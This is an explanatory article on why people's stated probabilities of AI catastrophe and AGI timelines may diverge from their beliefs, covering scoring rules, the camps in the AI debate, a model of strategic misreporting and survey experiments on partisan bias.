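# Expressive and advocacy-driven forecasts on AI risk and timelines

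## Stated probabilities about AI and the camps that quote them

An expressive forecast is a probability that someone states mainly to show allegiance or feeling. An advocacy-driven forecast is one that someone picks for its effect on an audience or on a published figure. People suspect both in the debate about artificial intelligence. Researchers, executives and campaigners put a probability on AI killing everyone, or name a year by which machines will match human ability, and newspapers and politicians repeat the figures. The probability of catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, which draws on a 2023 New York Times article, a Boston programmer seems to have used the term first, in 2009, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later made it popular.

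A stated probability is the number a person gives in a survey, on a forecasting platform or in public. It may not match what the person believes, and an outsider sees only the number.

### Forecasts, scores and pools

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0% and 100%. Other people can use the forecast only if the event is worded so that those who disagree beforehand would agree afterwards on whether it happened. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast public questions, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 as a better one. When the answer is known, Metaculus "resolves" the question and scores each forecaster.

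The simplest common score is the squared error, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Take someone who believes that an event has a 10% chance and is deciding what to say:

| Stated | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty, believing 10% |
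|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1000 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0981 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 30% | 0.4900 | 0.0900 | 0.1300 |

Whatever a forecaster believes, stating that belief honestly gives the lowest expected penalty. If the belief is *p* and the statement is *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule, and plausible-looking formulas can lack it. If the penalty were the gap between the forecast and the outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 10% would have an expected penalty of 0.1 + 0.8*q* and would do best to say 0%.

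The squared-error score barely penalizes small misstatements, because the added penalty is, on average, the square of the difference between the stated and believed probabilities. Saying 12% while believing 10% adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty. Stating one's true belief is also the best strategy only for a forecaster who cares about the score alone, and not about what readers do with the number.

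A pooled forecast combines many people's forecasts into one. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five equally weighted people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is the middle value, 5%, while the mean is 15.6%. The usual argument for pooling is that people have different information and make different mistakes, and the mistakes partly cancel out. Metaculus says this works only if the whole group is not biased in the same way, but people who advocate for the same cause may well be.

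### Catastrophe probabilities and timeline forecasts

Two kinds of AI forecast are in dispute. A catastrophe probability is the chance a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or something comparable. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a defined level of capability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do whatever humans can do.

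Waiting to see what happens will do little to settle which probabilities of AI catastrophe are right. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, made pundits accountable by tying predictions to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. This works poorly for human extinction, partly because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. A forecaster who expects to be scored only if people survive has an expected penalty proportional to *q*², where *q* is the stated probability of extinction, and so does best by stating 0%, whatever he or she believes. Survival is also weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99.9%, so the result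 favours the second person by a factor of only 1.11.

"Doom" is also loosely defined. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both give a 20% probability may therefore be estimating the chances of different events.

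One partial remedy is to ask about smaller disasters as well. Tetlock takes part in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones. Harford reports that the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, against 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe from any cause. This approach assumes that small harms are linked to large ones, which someone who expects a sudden loss of control would reject.

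Timelines are easier to check, within limits. If a person puts 50% on AGI before the end of 2028, anyone can score that forecast at the start of 2029. If another person's median is 2050, only the small share of probability they put before 2029 can be tested by then. Scoring also requires a definition of AGI that both sides accept, which is often missing. A claim that AI will "approach human reasoning" by a given year is too vague to resolve even after that year has passed.

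### The camps

The people who quote these numbers fall roughly into four camps. Opponents often give these camps unfriendly names, so this section describes each one by positions its members would recognize as their own.

The first camp expects catastrophe unless development slows or stops. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that if humanity builds superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than all humans, with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". Critics call such people doomers. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, and reports that many prefer the term "advocates for AI safety". They favour regulation, and several object to the idea that their case depends on short timelines. The computer scientist Stuart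 Russell told the interviewer that it "isn't about imminence". A high p(doom) does not determine what a person does about it. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reports that, according to Samuel Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, developers who think their technology could cause extinction keep building it partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

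A second camp wants faster development. Its members worry that overregulation will stifle the industry or, as President Trump has put it, that America will be in a very bad position if it does not win the race with China. People in this camp can still expect rapid progress. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI from a techno-optimist standpoint, expects AI to begin improving itself within a year but gives a p(doom) by 2050 of "literally zero". He argues that AI is a multiplayer game, in which somebody has to pay for every data center and no single system can take control of the future. Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, also records that Narayanan gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by 2050, an outcome he evidently does not count as doom.

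Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor speak for a third camp, which sees AI as a normal technology: powerful, but slow to spread through the economy and limited in how fast it can progress. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of their theses, including these, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. According to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. They also reject using probabilities of AI catastrophe to guide policy because, they argue, no validated method supports them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) write that they are not accusing forecasters of intending to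 mislead.

The last camp puts present harms first. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, quoted by TechCentral.ie, lists "discrimination, privacy-violations, psychological and environmental harms" that citizens already face. People in this camp usually want regulation too, but many think that others overstate the speed of AI progress and that talk of AGI distracts from current harms. A speaker's vocabulary often indicates their camp. Schneier (2023) observed that one faction describes the dangers in terms of safety and another in terms of ethics or integrity.

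Some people fit partly into two or three camps. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people overrate the risk of a takeover and names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. Belonging to a camp does not imply bad faith. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), holds that doomers and accelerationists alike "sincerely believe" in the courses of action they propose. He may well be right, but a person can sincerely want a policy and still skew a probability to support it.

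### Who quotes the numbers

In a budget speech in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said that people had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number of signatories at over 200 by November. According to their letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), the Commission, after a lengthy disclosure process, cited statements by the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI as the basis for the forecast. The signatories called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

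In September 2026, von der Leyen again relied on much the same kind of authority, this time in support of slowing down. She told the European Parliament that company heads were telling her it was time to pace development, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (Reuters, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026). A few executives' statements about the future can evidently reach the top of a government within months, whichever direction they point in.

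American officials have used timelines to discredit the people who gave them. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing release is evidence against a forecast of AGI within months, but only weak evidence against a forecast that puts most of its probability in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, called the posts by Krishnan and his colleague David Sacks "deranged and/or dishonest", so each side has accused the other of insincerity.

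Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe had their largest audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction that drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed him and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Members of Congress from both parties called for action, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*, while Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to extinction. Senator Ted Cruz, discussing the thread on television, said he had once asked Elon Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity and had heard "10-20%", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI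 Could Cause Extinction*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the warnings in support of their proposed ban on superintelligence.

Such figures can change when people repeat them. Some weeks later, L'Express attributed the estimate to Coxon and gave it as 10%, although it came from Hubinger, who had said *more than* 10%.

Campaigners also quote pooled estimates. Scher said on TVW that the median view among AI researchers in a survey by the research group AI Impacts was something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". A median of many researchers' estimates sounds more authoritative than one man's post, and campaigners on either side have reason to care where it falls.

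By October, officials were asking for probabilities. At a New York City Council hearing on a set of bills to restrain AI, the speaker, Julie Menin, asked company representatives to quantify the worst case, as Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered, "I don't know," and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was remotely acceptable. Companies facing new rules have an obvious reason to avoid giving a figure, and campaigners have a reason to give a large one.

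Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's own number for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios disagreed, noting that leading figures in AI had said similar things for years, and suggested that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Politicians and reporters often repeat the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

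People have long made forecasts for reasons other than prediction. Harford retells a story about Louis XI of France, who had resolved to execute his astrologer and, as a joke, asked the man to foretell his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, an answer meant to save his life rather than to state what he believed. When an AI researcher says 10%, or an executive says "next year", the speaker may mean exactly that, or may be rounding a vague fear, showing which side he or she is on, or trying to influence a senator. It can therefore be unclear how much a quoted number reflects the speaker's beliefs.

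## Why a stated probability can differ from belief

Suppose Ruth, an AI researcher, tells a journalist that AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. The table lists ways she could have come to say 30%. Several may apply at once, and the last three rows involve no insincerity.

| Cause | What it means | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting to show allegiance | Knowingly giving a figure other than one's belief, to show which side one is on | She believes 10%, but her friends take so low a number as a sign of complacency |
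| Misreporting to move an audience | Knowingly giving a figure other than one's belief, for its effect on listeners or on a published number | She believes 10% and thinks legislators will act only on something higher |
| Congenial inference | Sincerely reaching, on the spot, the conclusion that suits one's side | Only her side's arguments come to mind, and 30% seems right to her |
| Conformity | Shifting a figure towards what one's circle says | Her own analysis gives 60%, but nobody at her laboratory goes above 30% |
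| Career or commercial interest | Shifting a figure because a different one pays better | She believes 10%, but larger numbers bring grants and interviews |
| Vague definition | Speaker and listener have different events in mind | She counts any disaster that kills a million people, and the journalist writes "extinction" |
| Answer made up on the spot | The speaker had no figure until someone asked | She says 30% because it sounds worried without sounding certain |
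| Unstated condition | The figure assumes something about what governments or companies will do | She gives 50% without new regulation and 10% with it, and thinks the two equally likely |

### Misreporting on purpose

Political scientists call misreporting out of allegiance "cheerleading". *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) models a survey respondent who chooses between two answers to a factual question, one of which flatters her party. She values a correct answer at 1 and gets an additional *c* from giving the flattering answer. If she thinks that answer has a probability *p* of being correct, she gives it whenever *c* is at least 1 − 2*p*. She needs a *c* of 0.8 when *p* is 10%, but only 0.2 when *p* is 40%, and at 50% the slightest party loyalty is enough. The less sure respondents are, the weaker the loyalty needed to change their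 answers. Hardly anybody can be confident that the right figure for AI catastrophe is 10% and not 30%, so if the same logic carries over to probabilities, a mild wish to please one's friends could change the stated figure considerably.

According to the post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, many people have started to use a high p(doom) as an ingroup signal, which corrupts discussion of the actual probabilities. This is plausible, but people's motives are hard to infer from the number they state, because someone who really believes 30% would say the same thing to the same group.

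People can misstate a probability to influence an audience even if they don't care about belonging to a group. In the AI debate, sceptics suspect campaigners of inflating their numbers, while *Lying is cowardice not strategy* accuses many people in AI safety of playing their views down. According to the post, they reason that stopping AI progress would be best but is infeasible, so they should advocate something milder. They then avoid extreme claims, which would hurt their credibility on the milder proposal, but stop short of outright lies. The post counts this as lying because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs.

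A commenter on *Lying is cowardice not strategy* calls the post misleading. The commenter is friendly with many of the groups it attacks and often says openly that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, usually adding that this seems costly and politically difficult. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that many in the community are too timid, especially in policy work. Its example is SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The writer had urged the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction.

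If these critics are right, Ruth may privately believe 60%. A listener who lowers her stated 30% because she is a campaigner would move further from her real view.

### Leaning without lying

People seldom have a probability ready when asked for one. They construct it from whatever comes to mind, which their allegiances affect. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, give the example of Republicans who do not know what happened to unemployment under President Biden, but say it rose because they believe Democrats mishandle the economy. Ruth might get from "AI companies are reckless" to "about 30%" in the same way. Urging her to be honest would do little because she already is, but it might help to ask her for the best argument for a lower number. Political scientists have run experiments to separate this kind of inference from deliberate misreporting, but have not settled how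 much each contributes.

Forecasters who want to look well informed may shade their forecasts towards the consensus, as Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*. Suppose the public consensus for human-level AI is 2040 and Ruth's private evidence points to 2030. She gives the two equal weight, so she expects 2035. If she says 2035, listeners who assume she is honest will infer that her evidence pointed to 2030. She would look better informed if they thought it pointed to 2035, the date she expects to be right, and she can give that impression by saying 2037 or 2038. Once listeners expect such shading, they can no longer work out exactly where her evidence pointed. In the equilibrium that Marinovic and colleagues describe, a forecaster can credibly convey the direction in which her evidence departs from the consensus, but not how far.

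Forecasters can feel pressure to agree with the people who judge them. In a laboratory where most people say 25%, someone who believes 3% feels pressure to give a higher number. Moving towards one's colleagues can also be reasonable, since they may know something. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives an "inside view" of 42.22% and an "all-things-considered" view of 17.42%. The inside view is the figure that one's own arguments yield. The all-things-considered view usually allows for the chance that those arguments are wrong, partly by giving weight to people who disagree. One person can therefore have two honest numbers that differ by a factor of more than two. If a forecast already includes colleagues' opinions, averaging it with their forecasts counts those opinions twice.

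Career and commercial interests can bias a forecaster who isn't trying to please any side. Marinovic and colleagues extend their model to a market that rewards forecasters for leaning one way, as economists suspect happens with security analysts. In the model, the bias grows with the reward and shrinks as public information becomes more precise. There is very little precise public information about human extinction, so a given reward should distort a forecast of it more than a forecast of next year's inflation.

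Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that large AI companies "flood the zone" with potential future risks. He contrasts them with the American cigarette executives who decided in December 1953 to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. However, Axios described a split reaction to Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" estimate, which suggests that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's incentive is to overstate or understate risk. They would need to know this to correct for commercial bias.

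### Innocent causes

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to show how the wording of a question can change the probability someone states. One face of the die certainly has a star, and three more might. Asked how confident they are that a star *will* come up, someone might reasonably say one-sixth, since only one face is sure to have a star. Asked whether a star *could* come up, the same person might reasonably say four-sixths. Two people with identical knowledge can therefore say 17% and 67%. CSET holds that most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance, like not knowing which faces have stars, rather than randomness.

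A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers have any mental state that a probability of AI catastrophe would represent well, and thinks many of them filter the hypothesis out for lack of evidence. If this describes Ruth, she had no belief for her number to match or differ from, so there is no clear answer to whether she was sincere.

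Unstated conditions are harder to avoid in forecasts about AI than in forecasts about natural hazards. A reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil compares AI with an asteroid. A forecaster who leaves human action out of an asteroid estimate gets the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. Leaving human action out of an AI estimate gives no risk at all, because AI exists only if people build it. Every forecast of AI catastrophe therefore assumes something about what people will do. In the table, Ruth's 30% is the average of her estimates if nothing is done (50%) and if AI is regulated (10%). A campaigner who quotes 30% as the risk of doing nothing understates her estimate, and anyone who quotes it as the risk that remains after regulation overstates her estimate threefold.

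### A simple model of misreporting

Suppose that Ruth believes *p* and states *r*, and that she chooses *r* to make the following as large as possible:

−*k*(*r* − *p*)² + *b*·*r*

The first term is a penalty for stating a probability that differs from her belief. It has the same form as the squared-error score, and *k* is the weight she puts on accuracy. The second term is her gain from stating a higher number, where *b* is the benefit. For someone who gains from a low number, *b* is negative.

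Raising *r* slightly brings an extra benefit of *b* and an extra penalty of 2*k*(*r* − *p*). At the best *r* these are equal, which gives

*r* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*), kept between 0 and 1.

With a belief of 0.10 and a benefit of 0.2, the weight on accuracy makes the following difference:

| *k* | Added to belief, *b*/(2*k*) | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 30% |
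| 0.1 | 1.00 | 100% (the formula gives 110%) |

The amount added is the same whatever the belief, so it inflates small probabilities most in proportion. At *k* = 1, someone who believes 1% states 11%, and someone who believes 50% states 60%.

The 100% in the last row should not be taken too literally, because it assumes that each extra point is worth as much as the one before, and in practice audiences stop listening to people who sound extreme. Suppose instead that her circle favours some figure *m*, and she loses *g*(*r* − *m*)² by departing from it. Her best statement is then (*kp* + *gm*)/(*k* + *g*), a weighted average of her belief and the circle's figure. If *m* is 30% and she cares equally about accuracy and fitting in, she says 20% when she believes 10%, and 45% when she believes 60%. As *k* falls towards zero, everyone's statement approaches 30%. This version better describes conformity,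 which makes a group look more unanimous than it is.

### Why distant questions give little reason to be accurate

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives three sources for the weight *k*: the chance that someone later checks the claim and penalizes a lie, the effort of falsifying evidence, and people's intrinsic dislike of lying, for which he cites experiments. Making up a probability takes no effort, so only the chance of being checked and the dislike of lying apply to Ruth.

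The prospect of being scored does very little to keep a stated probability about 2100 close to the forecaster's belief. Suppose Ruth would give her score a weight *k* of 1 if she were certain to receive it at once, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone ever scores the question, and she cares 5% less about a score for each year she has to wait. Over the 74 years from 2026, the wait reduces the weight to about 0.022, and the chance of no score halves that to 0.011. With a benefit *b* of 0.2, the formula gives a probability far above 100%. Even a benefit of 0.002 turns a belief of 10% into a statement of about 19%. These assumptions are rough, and they may overstate the effect of scoring, since Ruth is unlikely to be alive in 2100. Many long-range forecasts are also too imprecise to judge, as Open Philanthropy notes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote,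 concludes that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

Only survivors could score a forecast of extinction, so the accuracy penalty becomes *k*(1 − *p*)*r*², and the best probability to state becomes *b*/(2*k*(1 − *p*)). With *b* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, a person who believes 10% says 11%, and a person who believes 1% says 10%. The stated probability therefore depends mostly on the benefit and very little on belief.

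One remedy is to score something that people can observe now. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked forecasters to predict other forecasters' forecasts. On questions with checkable answers, people randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. But rewarding people for guessing what others will say may also reward conformity. Scoring can fail even on questions that resolve soon. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgement Open and several related platforms was not proper.

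### Moving a pool, and being quoted alone

Part of *b* may come from influencing a published figure, and the size of that part depends on how many people contribute to the figure. If Ruth is one of 100 forecasters and raises her number from 10% to 100%, the mean rises by 0.9 percentage points. A benefit of 0.2 per unit of movement in the published figure is therefore worth only 0.002 to her per unit of her own forecast. At *k* = 1 she states 10.1%, which is almost exactly what she believes. If a newspaper quotes her alone, the whole 0.2 applies and she states 20%.

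In the earlier arithmetic for the 2100 question, 0.002 is enough to raise her stated probability to 19% even inside the pool, if scoring is her only reason to be accurate. If her dislike of lying adds 0.1 to *k*, she says about 11% in the pool but still nearly 100% when quoted alone. An ordinary dislike of lying can keep a member of a large survey roughly honest, but it may not be enough for a public figure with a strong motive.

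A larger pool does not weaken allegiance in this way. If Ruth enjoys stating a high probability for its own sake, the number of other forecasters does not matter to her. If 20 of the 100 forecasters share her motive and each adds 20 points, the mean rises by 4 points, although none of them could have moved it much alone.

Listeners can try to correct for exaggeration. In Kartik's model a sender almost always overstates, and a receiver who expects this discounts the claim and is not fooled on average. The sender can't simply stop exaggerating, because if everyone in Ruth's camp adds 10 points and listeners subtract 10, listeners will take an honest 10% to mean 0%. The correction fails at the top of the scale, where everyone who believes 90% or more says 100%. More seriously, Kartik assumes that both sides know how much the sender gains by exaggerating and loses by lying, but newspaper readers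 know neither about Ruth.

### Why sincere and insincere answers look alike

An outsider observes *r* and has to guess *p*, *b* and *k*. Many combinations give the same answer:

| Belief *p* | Benefit *b* | Weight *k* | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | any | 30% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 60% | −0.3 | 0.5 | 30% |

The same is true of groups. If one camp says 40% and another says 5%, they may sincerely disagree, or they may all believe 20%, with the first camp gaining from high numbers (*b* = 0.4) and the second from low ones (*b* = −0.3), both at *k* = 1. Collecting more answers of the same sort does not help distinguish these cases, since each new answer also depends on an unknown belief and motive.

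Evidence that seems to show whether forecasters believe their stated probabilities often fits either answer. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, debated threats to humanity. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. People who start from very different assumptions might well behave this way, but so might people who never based their number on arguments.

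One finding from the same tournament is weak evidence that the forecasts were sincere. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapon use. Someone who only wanted to support the AI-risk camp would have little reason to raise their nuclear estimate. But these participants may have wanted to seem serious about catastrophes in general, or may tend to give high numbers on any scale.

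Economists have the same difficulty with professional forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues concede that their estimate of exaggeration could be too high if forecasters hold different prior beliefs. By contrast, *Biased surveys*, a set of slides, estimates that honest beliefs are 30% to 100% less dispersed than the forecasts people post. The two differ largely in what they assume about people's motives.

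Separating belief from expression requires changing *b* or *k* while leaving *p* alone, for instance by paying randomly chosen respondents for correct answers. If two camps move closer together when money is at stake, they did not fully believe what they said before, or had not thought hard about it. If they stay apart, the result is harder to interpret. Bullock and colleagues point out that the camps may really disagree, or may value cheering for their side more than the payment. They may also be so unsure of the truth that they don't expect cheering to reduce their payment.

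## How often survey answers are insincere: the political science experiments

Since 2004, political scientists have offered randomly chosen survey respondents money for correct answers and compared their answers with those of unpaid respondents. This work mostly concerns American party politics, because Democrats and Republicans disagree about facts as well as policies. For instance, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan.

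Researchers usually measure the disagreement as a partisan gap. They code each answer from 0, the most Republican option, to 1, the most Democratic, and subtract one party's average from the other's. A gap of 100% would mean that all Democrats chose one end of the scale and all Republicans the other. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) cites an analysis of national election surveys from 1988 to 2008 that found an average gap of 15% on factual questions about the recent past.

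### Paying for correct answers

In October 2008, Bullock and colleagues asked 419 Democrats and Republicans ten political questions, with 20 seconds to answer each. A random half earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer, with each entry worth about 17 cents. On the eight questions where the parties clearly differed, the gap between them was 11.8% of the scale among respondents without the incentive and 5.3% among those with it.

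Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found much the same with questions about the economy. They measured the share of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party, minus the share that were wrong in the other direction. According to Malka and Adelman's summaries in their *Supplementary Online Materials*, paying $1 per correct answer cut this figure from 12.9 to 8.1 percentage points in 2004, a borderline statistically significant change, and paying $2 cut it from 9.9 to 3.8 points in 2008. But payment made no difference among the 2008 respondents who read a reminder that the questions were about President George W. Bush's time in office. The reminder may have made party loyalty feel more important, though this result comes from one subgroup in one fairly small study.

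If people knew the truth and were hiding it, paying them should also make their answers more accurate. The evidence for this is weaker. Bullock and Lenz report that accuracy rose in the first study by Prior and his co-authors but not in the second.

Many respondents may not have known the correct answer. In the model that Bullock and colleagues use, a person gives the flattering answer if their loyalty exceeds 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance they give that answer of being correct. A payment worth *I* for a correct answer multiplies this threshold by 1 + *I*. With *I* = 1 the threshold doubles, which raises it by 0.8 for someone whose *p* is 10% but by only 0.2 for someone whose *p* is 40%. At 50% the threshold stays at zero, so the payment has no effect on someone who has no idea which answer is correct.

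In a second experiment in 2012, Bullock and colleagues therefore paid some people for admitting ignorance. The 795 partisans answered by placing a slider that covered a fifth of the scale. One group earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. Another group could earn the same amounts, or could choose "don't know" and receive a guaranteed payment of between a fifth and a third as much. The partisan gap was 14.5% without payment, 5.8% with payment for correct answers, and 2.8% with payment for both correct answers and "don't know" responses.

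Almost half the answers in the last group were "don't know", compared with about 15% when people had that option but earned nothing by using it. A random slider position had a one-in-five chance of being right, so it was worth as much on average as the smallest "don't know" payment. Some people probably preferred the certain money. But many seem to have been unable to rule out any part of the scale, and in an ordinary survey they would have given an answer anyway. The fall from 5.8% to 2.8% is partly due to the scoring, because the researchers gave "don't know" the same value for both parties.

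Payment can also narrow the gap without making answers more honest. It gives people a reason to look answers up. To check for this, Bullock and colleagues included obscure questions, such as when Bangladesh became independent, and found that paid respondents did no better on them. Payment may also lead people to say what they think the researchers believe. That is a serious problem for questions like whether an election was stolen, where the two sides trust different authorities.

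The hardest problem is that payment encourages people to think as well as to be honest, so it can reduce both congenial inference and deliberate misreporting. Bullock and Lenz add a third possibility, that people who honestly rely on a rule such as "my party manages the economy well" trust it less when money is at stake. They call the difficulty of telling misreporting from biased inference something like "an empiricist's nightmare".

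Two later designs separate the explanations somewhat better. Khanna and Sood (2018) mentioned payment only after people had read the question, when much of any biased reasoning would already have happened. They showed people a table of results on whether bans on carrying concealed guns are associated with more or less crime, and offered 10 cents for reading it correctly. Among opponents of concealed carry whose table went against their views, 41% read it correctly without payment and 57% with it. Supporters whose table went against their views did no better when paid. This method works cleanly only on the first question, because after that people expect the money.

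Peterson and Iyengar let respondents read about each topic from one of five news sources before answering. Paying 50 cents cut the partisan gap in answers from 32% to 22%, but paid respondents were just as likely to choose a source that favoured their own party. This suggests that payment changed what people reported more than how they informed themselves, although paid respondents could have read the same sources with a more open mind.

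In an experiment relevant to pooled forecasts, Robbett and Matthews (2018) paid some people $1 for each correct answer of their own. Others voted on the answer in groups of 5 or 25 and earned $1 only if the majority was right. When no one could consult extra information, the partisan gap in answers was about 5% among individuals and about 13% in groups of either size. Rewarding a large pool for its accuracy seems to give each member little reason to be accurate.

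### Asking for honesty, or asking something else first

Researchers can also ask people to be honest. This costs nothing and gives respondents no reason to look up answers or guess what the researchers think. In a 2008 study by Prior and colleagues, an appeal for accuracy worked as well as paying $2 per answer, again only when the question did not mention Bush. But Bullock and colleagues also tried an appeal and found no effect.

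Berinsky (2018) tested two political rumours, that the Bush administration was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and found almost no misreporting. When he asked people to set their feelings aside, 34% of Republicans endorsed the Obama rumour, against 32% without the request. Among Democrats, 19% endorsed the 11 September rumour with the request and 22% without it. Neither difference was significant. In another study, he told people that respondents sometimes endorse statements they do not believe, and this also had little effect.

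Berinsky then told some Republicans that they would face five more minutes of questions if they said Obama was a Muslim. Of these, 41.6% said so anyway, compared with 44.4% of a control group. Among Democrats, the same warning cut endorsement of the 11 September rumour from 35.7% to 26.7%. But when people faced the extra questions for *rejecting* the rumour, endorsement rose by about 5.5 points, so some people evidently chose their answers to finish early. Berinsky subtracted this effect from the nine-point fall among Democrats and put misreporting at 3.5% of Democrats. Bullock and Lenz are cautious about this method because nobody knows how much those five minutes mattered to respondents. If people value their time as they did in an earlier door-to-door survey, avoiding the extra questions was worth about $3, more than most of the payments in other experiments.

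Another approach assumes that people sometimes answer the question they wish they had been asked. Diners who enjoyed the food but hated the service may rate the food badly if a survey asks only about the food. Asking about the service first removes their reason to do this. Yair and Huber (2020) applied this idea to dating profiles. Democrats rated people whose profiles identified them as Republicans or Trump supporters almost one point less attractive on a seven-point scale than people whose profiles did not mention politics. This bias fell by 48% when respondents could give their political opinion of the person first, or knew that they could give it later. Republicans showed no such bias even without the extra question. The drop does not prove that the original ratings were insincere, because the extra question might also change answers by reminding people of something or by making clear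 that the question about attractiveness is only about looks.

### Lists, photographs and voting records

In a list experiment, people read several statements and say how many they agree with, without saying which. A randomly chosen group sees one extra statement. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the extra statement, and no individual has to admit to it.

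Berinsky found that Republicans agreed with an average of 2.02 statements on a list of four, and 2.40 when he added "I believe Barack Obama is a Muslim". This suggests that about 37% believed it. When he asked directly, 44% agreed, which would mean that about 7% of Republicans misreported their belief. The same calculation gives 8% for Democrats. Since Democrats had no partisan reason to call Obama a Muslim, both figures may be mostly noise.

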